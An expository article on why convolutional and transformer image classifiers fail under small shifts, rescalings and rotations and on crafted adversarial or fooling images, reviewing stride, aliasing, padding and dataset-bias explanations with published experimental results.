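# Image classifier failures on small natural transformations and on hard natural photographs

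## The claim about human and machine vision, and the failures that bear on it

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and outputs a category from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "baseball". The most successful classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which are neural networks that apply the same small filters at every position of an image. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Convolutional networks often match people's scores on standard tests, yet they fail on pictures that people recognise easily. Some of these pictures are ordinary photographs, either unaltered or shifted by a single pixel. Others come from researchers' deliberate searches for images that make a classifier fail. Many researchers have taken such failures as evidence that convolutional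 networks recognise objects in a way that differs in kind from human vision. How strongly the failures support that claim depends on its exact meaning and on how the failing pictures were found.

### From pixels to a class

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, such as five by five. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. It then moves the filter along and repeats this. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative ones on its right gives a large number at vertical edges where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right, and a number near zero where the image is uniform. The grid of results is called a feature map, and it shows where in the picture the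 feature occurs. Each layer has many filters and so produces many maps. The next layer's filters run over those maps and can pick out corners, and filters in later layers can pick out parts of objects.

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a small network of this kind, LeNet-5, which formed the core of a commercial system for reading bank cheques. It takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A filter five pixels wide fits into 32 columns in 28 places, so each of the six filters in the first layer produces a map of 28 by 28. The next layer averages each block of two by two values, which leaves maps of 14 by 14. This shrinking step is called pooling, and a common variant, max-pooling, keeps the largest value in each block instead. The stride is the distance between one position of the filter or block and the next. With a stride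 of one, the network computes a value at every position, and with a stride of two, at every second one. Strides multiply from layer to layer. After five halvings, an image 224 pixels wide has become a map with 7 columns, and neighbouring columns stand for places 32 pixels apart.

The last layers turn the final maps into one score per class. In AlexNet, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), five convolutional layers feed into layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The network ends in a softmax, a formula that converts the raw scores for 1,000 classes into positive numbers that add up to one. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its top-1 prediction, the class with the highest score, was wrong on 39.7% of the test images,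 considerably better than any earlier result. The top-1 prediction doesn't show how far the highest class is ahead, so when it changes, the old class's score may have dropped sharply, or two classes with nearly equal scores may have switched order.

### What the design was supposed to guarantee

Because the same filter is applied at every position, shifting a picture shifts its feature map but leaves the map otherwise unchanged. Pooling then discards some of the information about exact position. LeCun and colleagues thought this desirable. To recognise a seven, they reasoned, a network needs to detect a corner at the upper right and a line ending somewhere below, but the precise coordinates hinder recognition because they vary from one writer to the next. They claimed that the design ensures "some degree of" invariance to shifts, changes of scale and distortions.

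Fukushima (1980) made an earlier and much bolder claim in *Neocognitron*, that the network's final response is "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all", nor by slight changes of shape or size. The best-known statement of this expectation comes from a 1982 paper he wrote with Miyake. The network is a direct ancestor of today's. Its layers alternate between "S-cells", which detect a feature at one place, and "C-cells", which respond if at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does. Fukushima took this arrangement from a model of the visual cortex by the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, and offered it as a working hypothesis about how brains recognise patterns.

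In the experiment behind the 1980 sentence, Fukushima simulated a network with an input of just 16 by 16 cells and showed it the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, at random positions. The network also worked with all ten digits, but only if he adjusted the parameters properly and presented the patterns skilfully, and small deviations had a critical effect.

Training was also meant to keep predictions stable when an object's position or size changes. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which software takes a crop of random size and location from each training photograph and resizes it to a standard size. Over many rounds, the network receives the same dog in different positions and at different sizes, always with the same label, so one would expect it to learn that these differences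 do not matter. Even so, a shift of one pixel can still change the top-1 prediction, and Azulay and Weiss found this too often to attribute it to a few odd examples.

### Crafted attacks and fooling images

The claim that these networks see unlike humans began before the work on one-pixel shifts, with images that researchers had made to fool them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an image *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel value staying in its valid range. The smallest change cannot be found exactly for a large network, so they used an optimisation algorithm that traded off the size of the change against the score of the wrong label. It succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet label a set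 of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which are hard to see even with the two versions side by side.

Random noise harms accuracy far less than crafted changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes of about 0.06 reduced that to zero. The failures therefore occupy small regions that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They are also not specific to one network, since networks with a different number of layers or different training data misclassified a fair number of the same altered images.

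The inference to human vision followed quickly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores are still "not learning the true underlying concepts". They also noted that linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the pixels, have the same weakness. This makes the attacks harder to use as an argument against convolutional networks in particular, and the digit experiments that Szegedy and colleagues tabulated include no convolutional networks. Research on the convolutional case continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

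In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that mean nothing to people but score highly with a network. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutates a population of images at random and keeps, for each class, the image AlexNet scores highest. When the pixels mutated independently, the images looked like television static, and after 20,000 rounds the median score across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though 45 classes had an image scoring 99% or more. When the algorithm evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contain features of the target class, such as red stitching on a white ground for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the score a little, which Nguyen and colleagues took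 as a sign that the networks learn small and middle-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object.

AlexNet has to spread its score over 1,000 classes and cannot output "none of these", whereas a person looking at static would say that. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with an extra class for fooling images, the median score of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method failed on handwritten digits, even after fifteen rounds.

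### What "unlike human vision" can mean

Those who make the claim do not always mean the same thing by it.

The weakest version of the claim is that a network's top-1 prediction for some images is not what a person would say. One such image is enough to prove this, and crafted attacks did so long ago. But this does not show that networks have a different kind of vision, because two people also disagree about some images, and a short-sighted person who misreads a road sign does not have a different kind of vision.

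A more demanding version of the claim concerns whether networks and people misclassify the same photographs. If a network and a person each name 90% of photographs correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos and Meding, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures how far this agreement exceeds the chance level. It found that convolutional networks were highly consistent with one another but barely more consistent with people than chance. Measuring error consistency requires testing people and networks on the same full set of images. A gallery of striking failures is not enough, because nobody knows which images were left out.

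The strongest version of the claim is that networks use different features or processes from humans to reach their answers, whatever those answers are. Nguyen and colleagues had this version in mind, and it matters most to anyone who wants to treat a network as a model of the brain. It is also the hardest to establish, because outputs do not show the process that produced them. Geirhos and Meding describe consistent errors as a necessary condition for similar strategies. Inconsistent errors are therefore evidence against similarity, but consistent errors do not establish it, because two quite different systems may both fail on a dark and blurry photograph. The early papers on crafted attacks inferred different processes from different answers without measuring the pattern of errors.

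### How people come by a failing image

The failures in the literature also differ in how much trying and discarding went on before anyone wrote them down.

- One fixed change, the same for every image. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and, in one of their tests, moved the cropping window diagonally by one pixel. They stress that they did not search for a harmful shift, so the share of changed predictions estimates how often such a shift does harm.
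- A random change. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its size. The error rate is again an average, though it depends heavily on the range, and 30 degrees is a tilt that anyone would notice.
- The worst of many changes. Engstrom and colleagues also tried many rotations and shifts on each image and kept the most damaging. Their full grid has five shifts in each direction and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of fooling the classifier, ten attempts would succeed on 18% of images and 775 on practically all of them. Real attempts on one image are not independent, but the arithmetic gives an idea of what searching alone can do.
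- A photograph kept because a classifier failed on it. Nobody alters anything here; someone runs a classifier over a pool of photographs and discards those it gets right. Computer vision has long had a relative of this in hard-negative mining, which picks out the training examples a model handles worst in order to train on them more, and Szegedy and colleagues compare their own method to it. The classifier that did the filtering fails on all of the resulting set by construction.
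- A photograph gathered without consulting any classifier. Here the error rate describes how the classifier copes with that sort of photograph, although a person still decided what to photograph and how.
- Pixel-level optimisation, as in the crafted attacks above. A rotation and shift has three adjustable numbers, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. Engstrom and colleagues call such perturbations contrived and unlikely to occur in the real world.

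The failures in this list do not divide neatly into the familiar categories of natural failures and crafted attacks. A natural failure is an error on an unaltered photograph, or on one that has undergone an ordinary shift, rotation or rescaling that nobody chose for its effect. A crafted attack is found by searching for an input that makes the classifier fail. By these definitions, the worst of 775 small rotations and shifts is a crafted attack, although any of them could occur with any camera. A photograph selected because a classifier got it wrong is a natural failure, although someone may have searched a very large pool to find it.

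Natural failures can occur in ordinary use, without anyone constructing them. But a crafted attack usually comes with the original image, so a person can compare the two and see no difference that should matter, whereas an unaltered photograph that a network misclassifies may be hard for people too. Are natural failures stronger evidence than crafted attacks that convolutional networks see differently from humans, and if so, is the evidence stronger for a difference in answers, in errors or in processes?

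## Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

The main reason a one-pixel shift changes a network's output is the network's stride, and a reader can work through the effect with pencil and paper. Azulay and Weiss traced the failures to the fact that most network designs ignore the sampling theorem, a rule of signal processing about how densely one must sample a signal to preserve its content. The treatment of image borders contributes too. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network without the usual stack of small filters, also have a large stride.

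### A network without stride

If every filter in a network moves one pixel at a time, shifting the picture shifts each feature map by the same amount. This remains true when the network applies nonlinear functions that act on one value at a time, and when more layers are added. The sum of a feature's response *r*(*x*) over all positions *x* therefore stays the same, because the shift only changes where each value appears.

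ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, two of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, end with such a step. They average each final map over all positions (global average pooling) and compute the class scores from those averages alone. If every layer had a stride of one, such a network would give a picture and its shifted copy identical scores, whether or not it had been trained on similar images. The argument doesn't apply to AlexNet, whose last layers have a separate weight for every position in the map. It also holds only if the object stays clear of the image's edge, which is a substantial restriction.

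Designers use strides anyway, because computing every feature at every position costs too much on large images.

### What the stride throws away

A detector might respond only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of its field of view. Its map would then be a single 1 surrounded by zeros. With a stride of two, the network keeps only the even positions. The kept values sum to 1 if the eye lies on an even pixel, but if the dog then moves by one pixel, they sum to 0 and the later layers receive no sign of an eye.

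Max-pooling, which people often credit with making networks tolerant of shifts, has a milder form of the same flaw. Keeping the larger value of each pair in the row 0, 1, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, which sums to 2. If the row shifts right by one place, it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the result is 0, 1, which sums to 1.

A shift of two pixels would do no harm in either example, since the network would keep the same values one position further along. But strides multiply from layer to layer, so a deep network preserves its values in this way only for much larger shifts. Signal processing researchers knew about the problem long before. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) wrote in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling" unless the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system. (Subsampling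 means skipping positions.) They were discussing wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of finer and coarser detail and keep only some samples of each band. In their example, the input has exactly the shape of one wavelet, so a single coefficient carries the whole signal and all the others are zero. After a shift of one sample, the signal spreads over many coefficients in several bands.

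InceptionResNetV2 has a total subsampling factor of 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) possible shifts in two dimensions. A network that halves its feature maps five times has a factor of 32, so exact invariance holds for one in 1,024.

### When skipping positions does no harm

A stride loses no information if the kept values determine the skipped ones. Any feature map is a sum of slow and fast waves, and by the sampling theorem, the kept values determine the whole map if there are more than two of them in each cycle of its fastest wave. To meet this condition, every wave must take more than four pixels to repeat at a stride of two, and more than 64 at a stride of 32. Waves that repeat too quickly show up in the samples as slower waves that weren't in the map, which is called aliasing. For example, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, sampled at every second position,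 becomes 1, 1, 1, the same as a uniform surface, and after a one-pixel shift it becomes 0, 0, 0.

Azulay and Weiss call a feature shiftable, for a given subsampling factor, if one can compute its response at every position from the responses at the positions the network keeps:

*r*(*x*) = Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) *r*(*x*ᵢ)

Here the *x*ᵢ are the kept positions, and *B* is a fixed function that sets how much each kept value contributes to the positions around it. To see what this buys, sum both sides over all positions *x*:

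Σₓ *r*(*x*) = Σₓ Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) *r*(*x*ᵢ) = Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ) Σₓ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) = *K* Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ)

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The sum Σₓ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) adds up the same function wherever its centre lies, so it is a constant, *K*. The total over the kept positions is therefore the total over all positions divided by *K*. As in a network without stride, moving the picture doesn't change the total over all positions, so it doesn't change the total over the kept positions either, though the individual values may still change a lot.

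The proof also covers some movements other than a shift of the whole picture. If parts of a scene each move by their own fixed amount, the proof still holds for the total of any feature that responds to only one part. An animal changing its posture moves roughly like this.

The term "shiftable" comes from Simoncelli and colleagues, who proved that a set of samples is shiftable exactly when its power, the sum of the squared values, stays the same for every shift of every input. They also showed that a transform that skips samples in both position and scale cannot be shiftable in both, so it cannot be stable when objects are either moved or enlarged. Skipping positions without losing shiftability requires filters that respond to a limited band of frequencies, and such filters extend over the whole signal, whereas skipping scales requires filters of limited extent. Their proof concerns linear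 transforms, but it gives little reason to expect that a network will handle rescaling automatically.

### Why blurring first is not enough

The textbook remedy is to blur a map before skipping positions, which weakens or removes the fast waves. Azulay and Weiss give a small example in which this works until the network applies its next nonlinear function. The input is a row of seven values with a single spike, either at position 4 or one place to the left, at position 3. The blur replaces the spike with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and a stride of two then keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Finally, ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in these networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 5, it outputs *x* − 5 or zero, whichever is larger.

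| Step | Spike at position 4 | Sum | Spike at position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with threshold 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

With blurring, both rows sum to 8 despite the stride. This is half of 16, so *K* is 2. After the ReLU, one row has a response and the other has none. Azulay and Weiss print 6 where the table has 1, which would be right for a function that passes on any value above 5 unchanged. Their conclusion holds with either number, since both differ from zero.

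A ReLU can make the samples depend on the spike's position even when the blur before it is ideal. The 1-4-6-4-1 blur is a compromise that weakens fast waves without removing all of them. Its sampled rows 4, 4 and 1, 6, 1 have the same sum, but their powers, or sums of squares, are 32 and 38. By the criterion of Simoncelli and colleagues, which requires constant power, the samples were therefore not quite shiftable even before the ReLU. In an appendix, Azulay and Weiss instead use an ideal filter that removes every wave above the limit. If the spike falls on a kept position, the samples are then a single 1 among zeros. If it falls between two kept positions, the two largest samples are about 0.64 each, with smaller values of alternating sign on both sides. Both rows have a sum of 1 and a power of 1, but a ReLU with a threshold of 0.8 leaves 0.2 in the first row and only zeros in the second.

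The ReLU treats each value separately, so applying it before the stride gives the same final values as applying it afterwards. Applied to the full row, it turns 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 back into 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. This undoes the blur, and the stride once again either keeps the 1 or skips it. Azulay and Weiss prove the general version. For any layer after a stride of *s*, one can get the same values by skipping nothing at first, spreading the weights of the later filters *s* positions apart, and taking every *s*-th value at the end. If the dense map just before that last step contains waves too fast for the stride, the layer is not shiftable, however carefully the network blurred its input.

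In a purely linear network, blurring the photograph once, to suit the total stride, would be enough to prevent aliasing. For a total stride of 32, only waves longer than 64 pixels would survive, or about three and a half cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. But nonlinear functions between the strides can create new short waves, which the next stride then aliases. Azulay and Weiss can guarantee shiftability only for a network that applies all its nonlinear functions at a stride of one, then blurs sufficiently and subsamples once at the end. In an ordinary network, blurring before each stride may reduce the damage, but whether the features end up shiftable depends on the learned weights and thresholds.

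### Whether training can supply the blur

If a network trains on many shifted copies of its pictures, those weights could in principle become smooth filters that leave little to alias. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) looks for places where the architecture rules this out. A filter must combine neighbouring positions to blur, so a filter one pixel wide can't do it and multiplies all frequencies by the same factor. ResNets have such filters in some of their skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the next few layers and add it back in. Where the maps shrink, these connections use one-by-one filters with a stride of two, which drop three of every four positions without smoothing them first. By contrast, the seven-by-seven filters in the first layer are wide enough to learn a blur.

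A network that can implement a blur to prevent aliasing doesn't necessarily learn one. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that an image classifier capable of implementing anti-aliasing filters still let aliasing occur in its intermediate layers. In another experiment, they tested whether networks could distinguish different oscillations in the input, and found that redundancy between channels, the parallel maps within a layer, played an important part in the networks' success. So aliasing in one map doesn't necessarily destroy information if another map has sampled the same detail differently.

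In *Aliasing in Convnets*, Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) describe this trade between channels mathematically for a single linear layer with one-dimensional filters and borders that wrap around. Such a layer preserves energy if the sum of its squared outputs is always the same multiple of the sum of its squared inputs. For this, its filters together must respond equally strongly to every frequency, and its aliasing terms must be zero. An aliasing term measures how much the filters together mix two frequencies that the stride makes indistinguishable. Each term adds up contributions from all the filters, and these contributions can cancel one another. With suitably scaled random starting weights and a filter length divisible by the stride, the terms average zero, and their variance is between 0.004 and 0.008 for a layer of 256 filters.

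Preserving energy does not guarantee shift invariance. Orthogonal wavelet transforms preserve energy too, but in the example of Simoncelli and colleagues their coefficients change sharply when the input shifts. The shift moves power between bands without changing the total. In a network, a ReLU then acts on each map separately, so the cancellation between filters no longer helps. The 2025 analysis covers only the linear part of a layer, so it does not change Azulay and Weiss's argument about nonlinear functions.

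### What the border gives away

Even with a stride of one, invariance can fail at the edges. A filter five pixels wide, centred on the outermost column, extends two pixels past the edge. Networks commonly fill the missing pixels with zeros, which keeps the map the same size as the picture. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use this zero padding to work out where an object is. For example, a filter whose only nonzero weight is at one end can copy every pixel two columns to the left. A bright dot in column 10 reappears in column 8. A dot in column 1 would reappear in column −1, which does not exist, so the response is lost. The largest value in the map is 1 for the dot in column 10 and 0 for the dot in column 1, although the same filter ran over the whole picture.

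They confirmed this with a very small network: one layer with a single five-by-five filter, followed by a ReLU and the maximum over all positions. The network had to classify whether an image patch lay at the top left or the bottom right of a picture. It was always right, even though the patch was identical in both cases and an invariant network could only have guessed.

The effect of the image border extends far into the image, because a unit in a deep layer draws on a very large area. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the location task with small ImageNet photographs on a black background and added wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the border, while every pixel in a standard 224 by 224 image is within 112 pixels of one. Networks trained for the task from the start succeeded at the greatest distances. Fixed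 filters from ordinary ImageNet training did worse, but better than random filters, so training on photographs alone had made position easier to recover.

Networks also use position when it predicts the label. In another test, Kayhan and van Gemert defined the class only by whether a red block lay to the left or right of a green one, but they placed the blocks near the top in all training images of one class and near the bottom in all those of the other. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement and 8.4% on images with the two classes' positions swapped. With no padding, accuracy fell from 100% to 0.2% after the swap. Wrapping the image around at its edges gave 73.7% on both sets, and padding widely enough for every filter weight to reach every pixel gave 89.7% on both.

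Amirul Islam, Sen Jia and Neil Bruce had found the position signal independently, in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020). They trained a small read-out network to recover position from the feature maps of VGG16, and it did much worse when VGG16 had no zero padding. A follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), concludes that a network without padding cannot encode position. This seems to contradict the 0.2%, but the two groups most likely measured different things. Without padding, each value in a map depends only on the pixels under its filter, so its position can't be read from that value alone. But the filter covers pixels near the edge fewer times than pixels in the middle. As a five-wide filter slides across a row, for example, it covers the outermost pixel once and a central pixel five times. A maximum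 or sum over the whole map can reflect that difference.

For ordinary photographs, the border seems to matter less than the stride. Kayhan and van Gemert tested ResNets on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using two copies of each image with different diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. The two copies got different answers in 9% to 14% of pairs, depending on the network, and the wider padding lowered that rate by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

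### The patch grid of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of numbers with one shared set of weights. This step is a convolution whose filter and stride are both 16 pixels wide. The network then relates the squares through attention, which updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. If the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every square loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all the lists change. Only a shift of 16 pixels groups the same pixels together again. Even then the output may differ, because these networks usually add a code for each square's position.

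Cutting the image into squares doesn't simply blur it either. A 16×16 colour square holds 768 numbers, and a common size of vision transformer turns it into a list of 768, so almost all the fine detail can pass through. Wavelets also produce only as many coefficients as the signal has samples, and Simoncelli and colleagues found that they typically break the sampling theorem's limit as a result.

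Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, treats the grid's starting point as an arbitrary choice and averages results over several. The tests used tasks that need an output for every pixel or image point, such as labelling each pixel of a street scene. On one street-scene benchmark, averaging a fixed network's results over four grid placements, half a square apart, raised the score from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100, and using sixteen placements added almost nothing. Averaging over four ordinary shifted copies of the image gave 53.2. Grid placement therefore has a measurable effect on these tasks, but a small one on average. Ercan did not test whole-image classification, so the experiment does not show how often a photograph's label depends on the grid.

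### From changed features to a changed answer

These arguments all concern features, but a failure in the one-pixel tests is a change of label. In a network that ends in global average pooling, each class score is a weighted sum of the averaged features. A shift changes those averages, but the top-1 prediction changes only if that change is enough to close the gap between the leading class and another class. The proofs put no useful limit on the size of the change or the gap. Training could also produce weights that give aliased features little influence, and Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that one cannot tell in advance whether aliasing will hurt a task as abstract as naming objects.

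Azulay and Weiss proved an equivalence by which one could make a strided network invariant to shifts, borders aside, without changing its learned weights. One would spread its filters apart, apply them at every position, and average the outputs over all positions. A label that flips after a one-pixel shift may therefore result from the grid on which the network computes its features, and it is weak evidence that the features themselves are unlike the ones people use.

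Azulay and Weiss tested where real networks lose their invariance to shifts. They trained separate classifiers on the features at various depths of three networks, then shifted the input by one pixel. The classifiers on early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time. This rate rose with depth, as one would expect if each additional stride and nonlinear function reduces invariance further. The rate for the complete network has to be measured, and it depends heavily on the photograph.

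## How often small shifts, rescalings and rotations change the answer

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel change alters a label by running six trained networks on their sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three came from Keras and three from PyTorch, two software packages that offer ready-trained models. Each package supplied a VGG16, with 16 layers, and a ResNet50, with 50. The other two were the much deeper InceptionResNetV2 from Keras and DenseNet121 from PyTorch.

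### The same pixel shift for every image

These networks expect an input of a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, while photographs come in many sizes. There are therefore several ways to produce two pictures that differ by one pixel, and Azulay and Weiss used four:

- Crop. They cut out and resized a random square, as in training, then did the same with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
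- Black border. They shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, put it at a random place in a black image of 224 by 224, and then moved it by one pixel.
- Inpainted border. They did the same, but filled the area around the photograph with weighted averages of its nearby pixels instead of black.
- Rescaling. They left the small photograph where it was in the black image and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

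They recorded how often the top-1 prediction changed and the average change in the probability of the first picture's top class. They included the second measure because the prediction can change when two classes are nearly tied, even if neither probability moves much.

Close to 30% of answers changed in the worst combinations of network and protocol. The table shows the rates for the networks Azulay and Weiss compared across the two packages.

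| Network | Source of the weights | Answers changed, crop | Answers changed, black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss point out that the failures occur in both packages and in every design. The rates vary widely, though, even within one design. After a crop shift, one of the two ResNet50s changed its answer more than twice as often as the other. With 1,000 photographs, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so the gap must come from the training or from how the software handles the images.

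The probability of the leading class moved by about 4 percentage points on average in the crop test with the PyTorch networks, and by 6 to 9 points with the black border. These averages show that the outputs as a whole are unsteady, but they include photographs whose label stayed the same, so they don't show how far the scores moved when the label changed.

A changed answer isn't always a new mistake, since the network may have been wrong before the shift and right after it, or wrong both times in different ways. The 6% therefore measures instability, and the loss of accuracy from such a shift could be much smaller. Azulay and Weiss judged the differences between the paired images imperceptible and the objects equally recognisable in both. They did not test other people, but few readers will dispute this judgment for a one-pixel shift.

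### Small pictures and unusual photographs

The crop test changed the networks' answers far less often than the black border did. Either the border itself makes a network's answers less stable, or any picture unlike the training pictures does. Azulay and Weiss ran two experiments to distinguish these explanations.

One experiment tested embedded photographs of different sizes. Near 220 pixels, almost the full width that VGG16 and ResNet50 expect, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed about 10% of answers. Near 100 pixels, it changed about 30% of the more modern networks' answers. This fits the idea that networks are stable only at the sizes they were trained on, but doesn't prove it, because a smaller photograph also has more border around it and less detail in it.

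In the other experiment, which used no borders, Azulay and Weiss scored 1,000 centre-cropped test photographs for how typical each was of the training set. They took the list of averaged features that ResNet50 computes just before its class scores, correlated the list for each test photograph with the lists for all the training photographs, and averaged the ten highest correlations. A close-up of a dog's face in the middle of the frame has many near neighbours in the training set and gets a high score, while the same dog at a distance among other objects gets a low one.

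Moving the cropping window by one pixel changed almost no answers for the most typical photographs. For the least typical ones, the share that changed approached 30%, as high as in the worst border tests, although these were ordinary photographs cropped in the usual way. The curves for three networks were similar, even though the typicality score used only ResNet50's features.

Confidence probably explains part of the effect of typicality, since the two are correlated and nobody varied them separately. A network usually gives a familiar kind of picture a high probability, so the leading class is far ahead and a small disturbance cannot close the gap. The average change in probability doesn't rule out confidence as the full explanation, because the softmax formula flattens out near 1, where even a sizeable change in the raw score hardly moves the probability. Azulay and Weiss found that one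 network's confidence does predict the instability of the others, but apparently less well than typicality does.

ImageNet photographs tend to show objects at particular sizes and positions, which is called photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the photographs of one category, Tibetan terriers, and recorded where the eyes were and how far apart, which indicates how large the dog appears. Almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss then extended the analysis to all ImageNet categories with a chi-squared test, which checks whether observed counts differ from expected ones by more than chance would allow, and described the dataset as extremely biased in the sizes and locations of its objects.

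It also explains why random cropping during training improves stability less than one would expect. If nearly every terrier appears as a large face near the centre, the network can label all the crops correctly by being stable over a narrow range of positions and sizes, and training does not penalise instability for a small terrier in the corner.

### Rotations, and the worst case

Azulay and Weiss applied one small change per photograph, but earlier work had searched for changes that alter the classifier's answer. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed a way to measure how stable any classifier is under geometric transformations such as rotation. Their method computes how large a transformation must be to change the classifier's answer on each image, then averages the result over many images. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that small rotations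 and shifts can fool neural networks.

Engstrom and colleagues measured how accurate networks remain when images are rotated and shifted within fixed limits. They tested networks on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet, for which they used a ResNet50. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, where the images were 299 pixels wide. They filled the gaps at the edges with black pixels.

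The grid of 775 combinations has angles two degrees apart and, on ImageNet, shifts 12 pixels apart. This experiment therefore did not test one-pixel shifts, and a finer grid could only lower the worst-case accuracy further. The table shows the networks' accuracy when the transformation came from different sources.

| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
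| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst found by following the gradient | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of the full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The ImageNet network loses about 13 percentage points of accuracy when the tilt and shift are chosen at random, and 45 when they are chosen to do the most damage. The random figure is the relevant one for a camera that nobody is trying to deceive, but it assumes that every tilt up to 30 degrees is equally likely, which isn't true of most photographs.

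The failures are also concentrated in certain photographs. If every ImageNet picture had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after each random transformation, and the attempts were independent, only about 1% would be classified correctly in ten out of ten attempts. The actual figure was 47.8%, and 31.4% were classified correctly across the entire grid. Most images in these experiments were misclassified under only a few transformations, but a significant share failed on a fifth of the grid or more. This resembles the typicality result, though Engstrom and colleagues did not measure typicality.

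Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On ImageNet, accuracy was 60.4% under the worst shift alone and 45.0% under the worst rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 66.2% and 24.7%. Blur may partly explain the very low CIFAR-10 numbers. After a rotation, pixels no longer fall on the grid, so the software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes noticeable detail from a picture only 32 pixels wide.

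### Why following the gradient does worse than guessing

Attackers usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the current input most increases the loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The attacker takes a small step along the gradient, recomputes it and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues did this for 200 steps, adjusting only the angle and the two shifts.

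On ImageNet, this left the accuracy at 63.1%, about the same as after one random transformation. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy slightly less than a random transformation did. Trying ten random transformations and keeping the most harmful one lowered accuracy far more on all three datasets.

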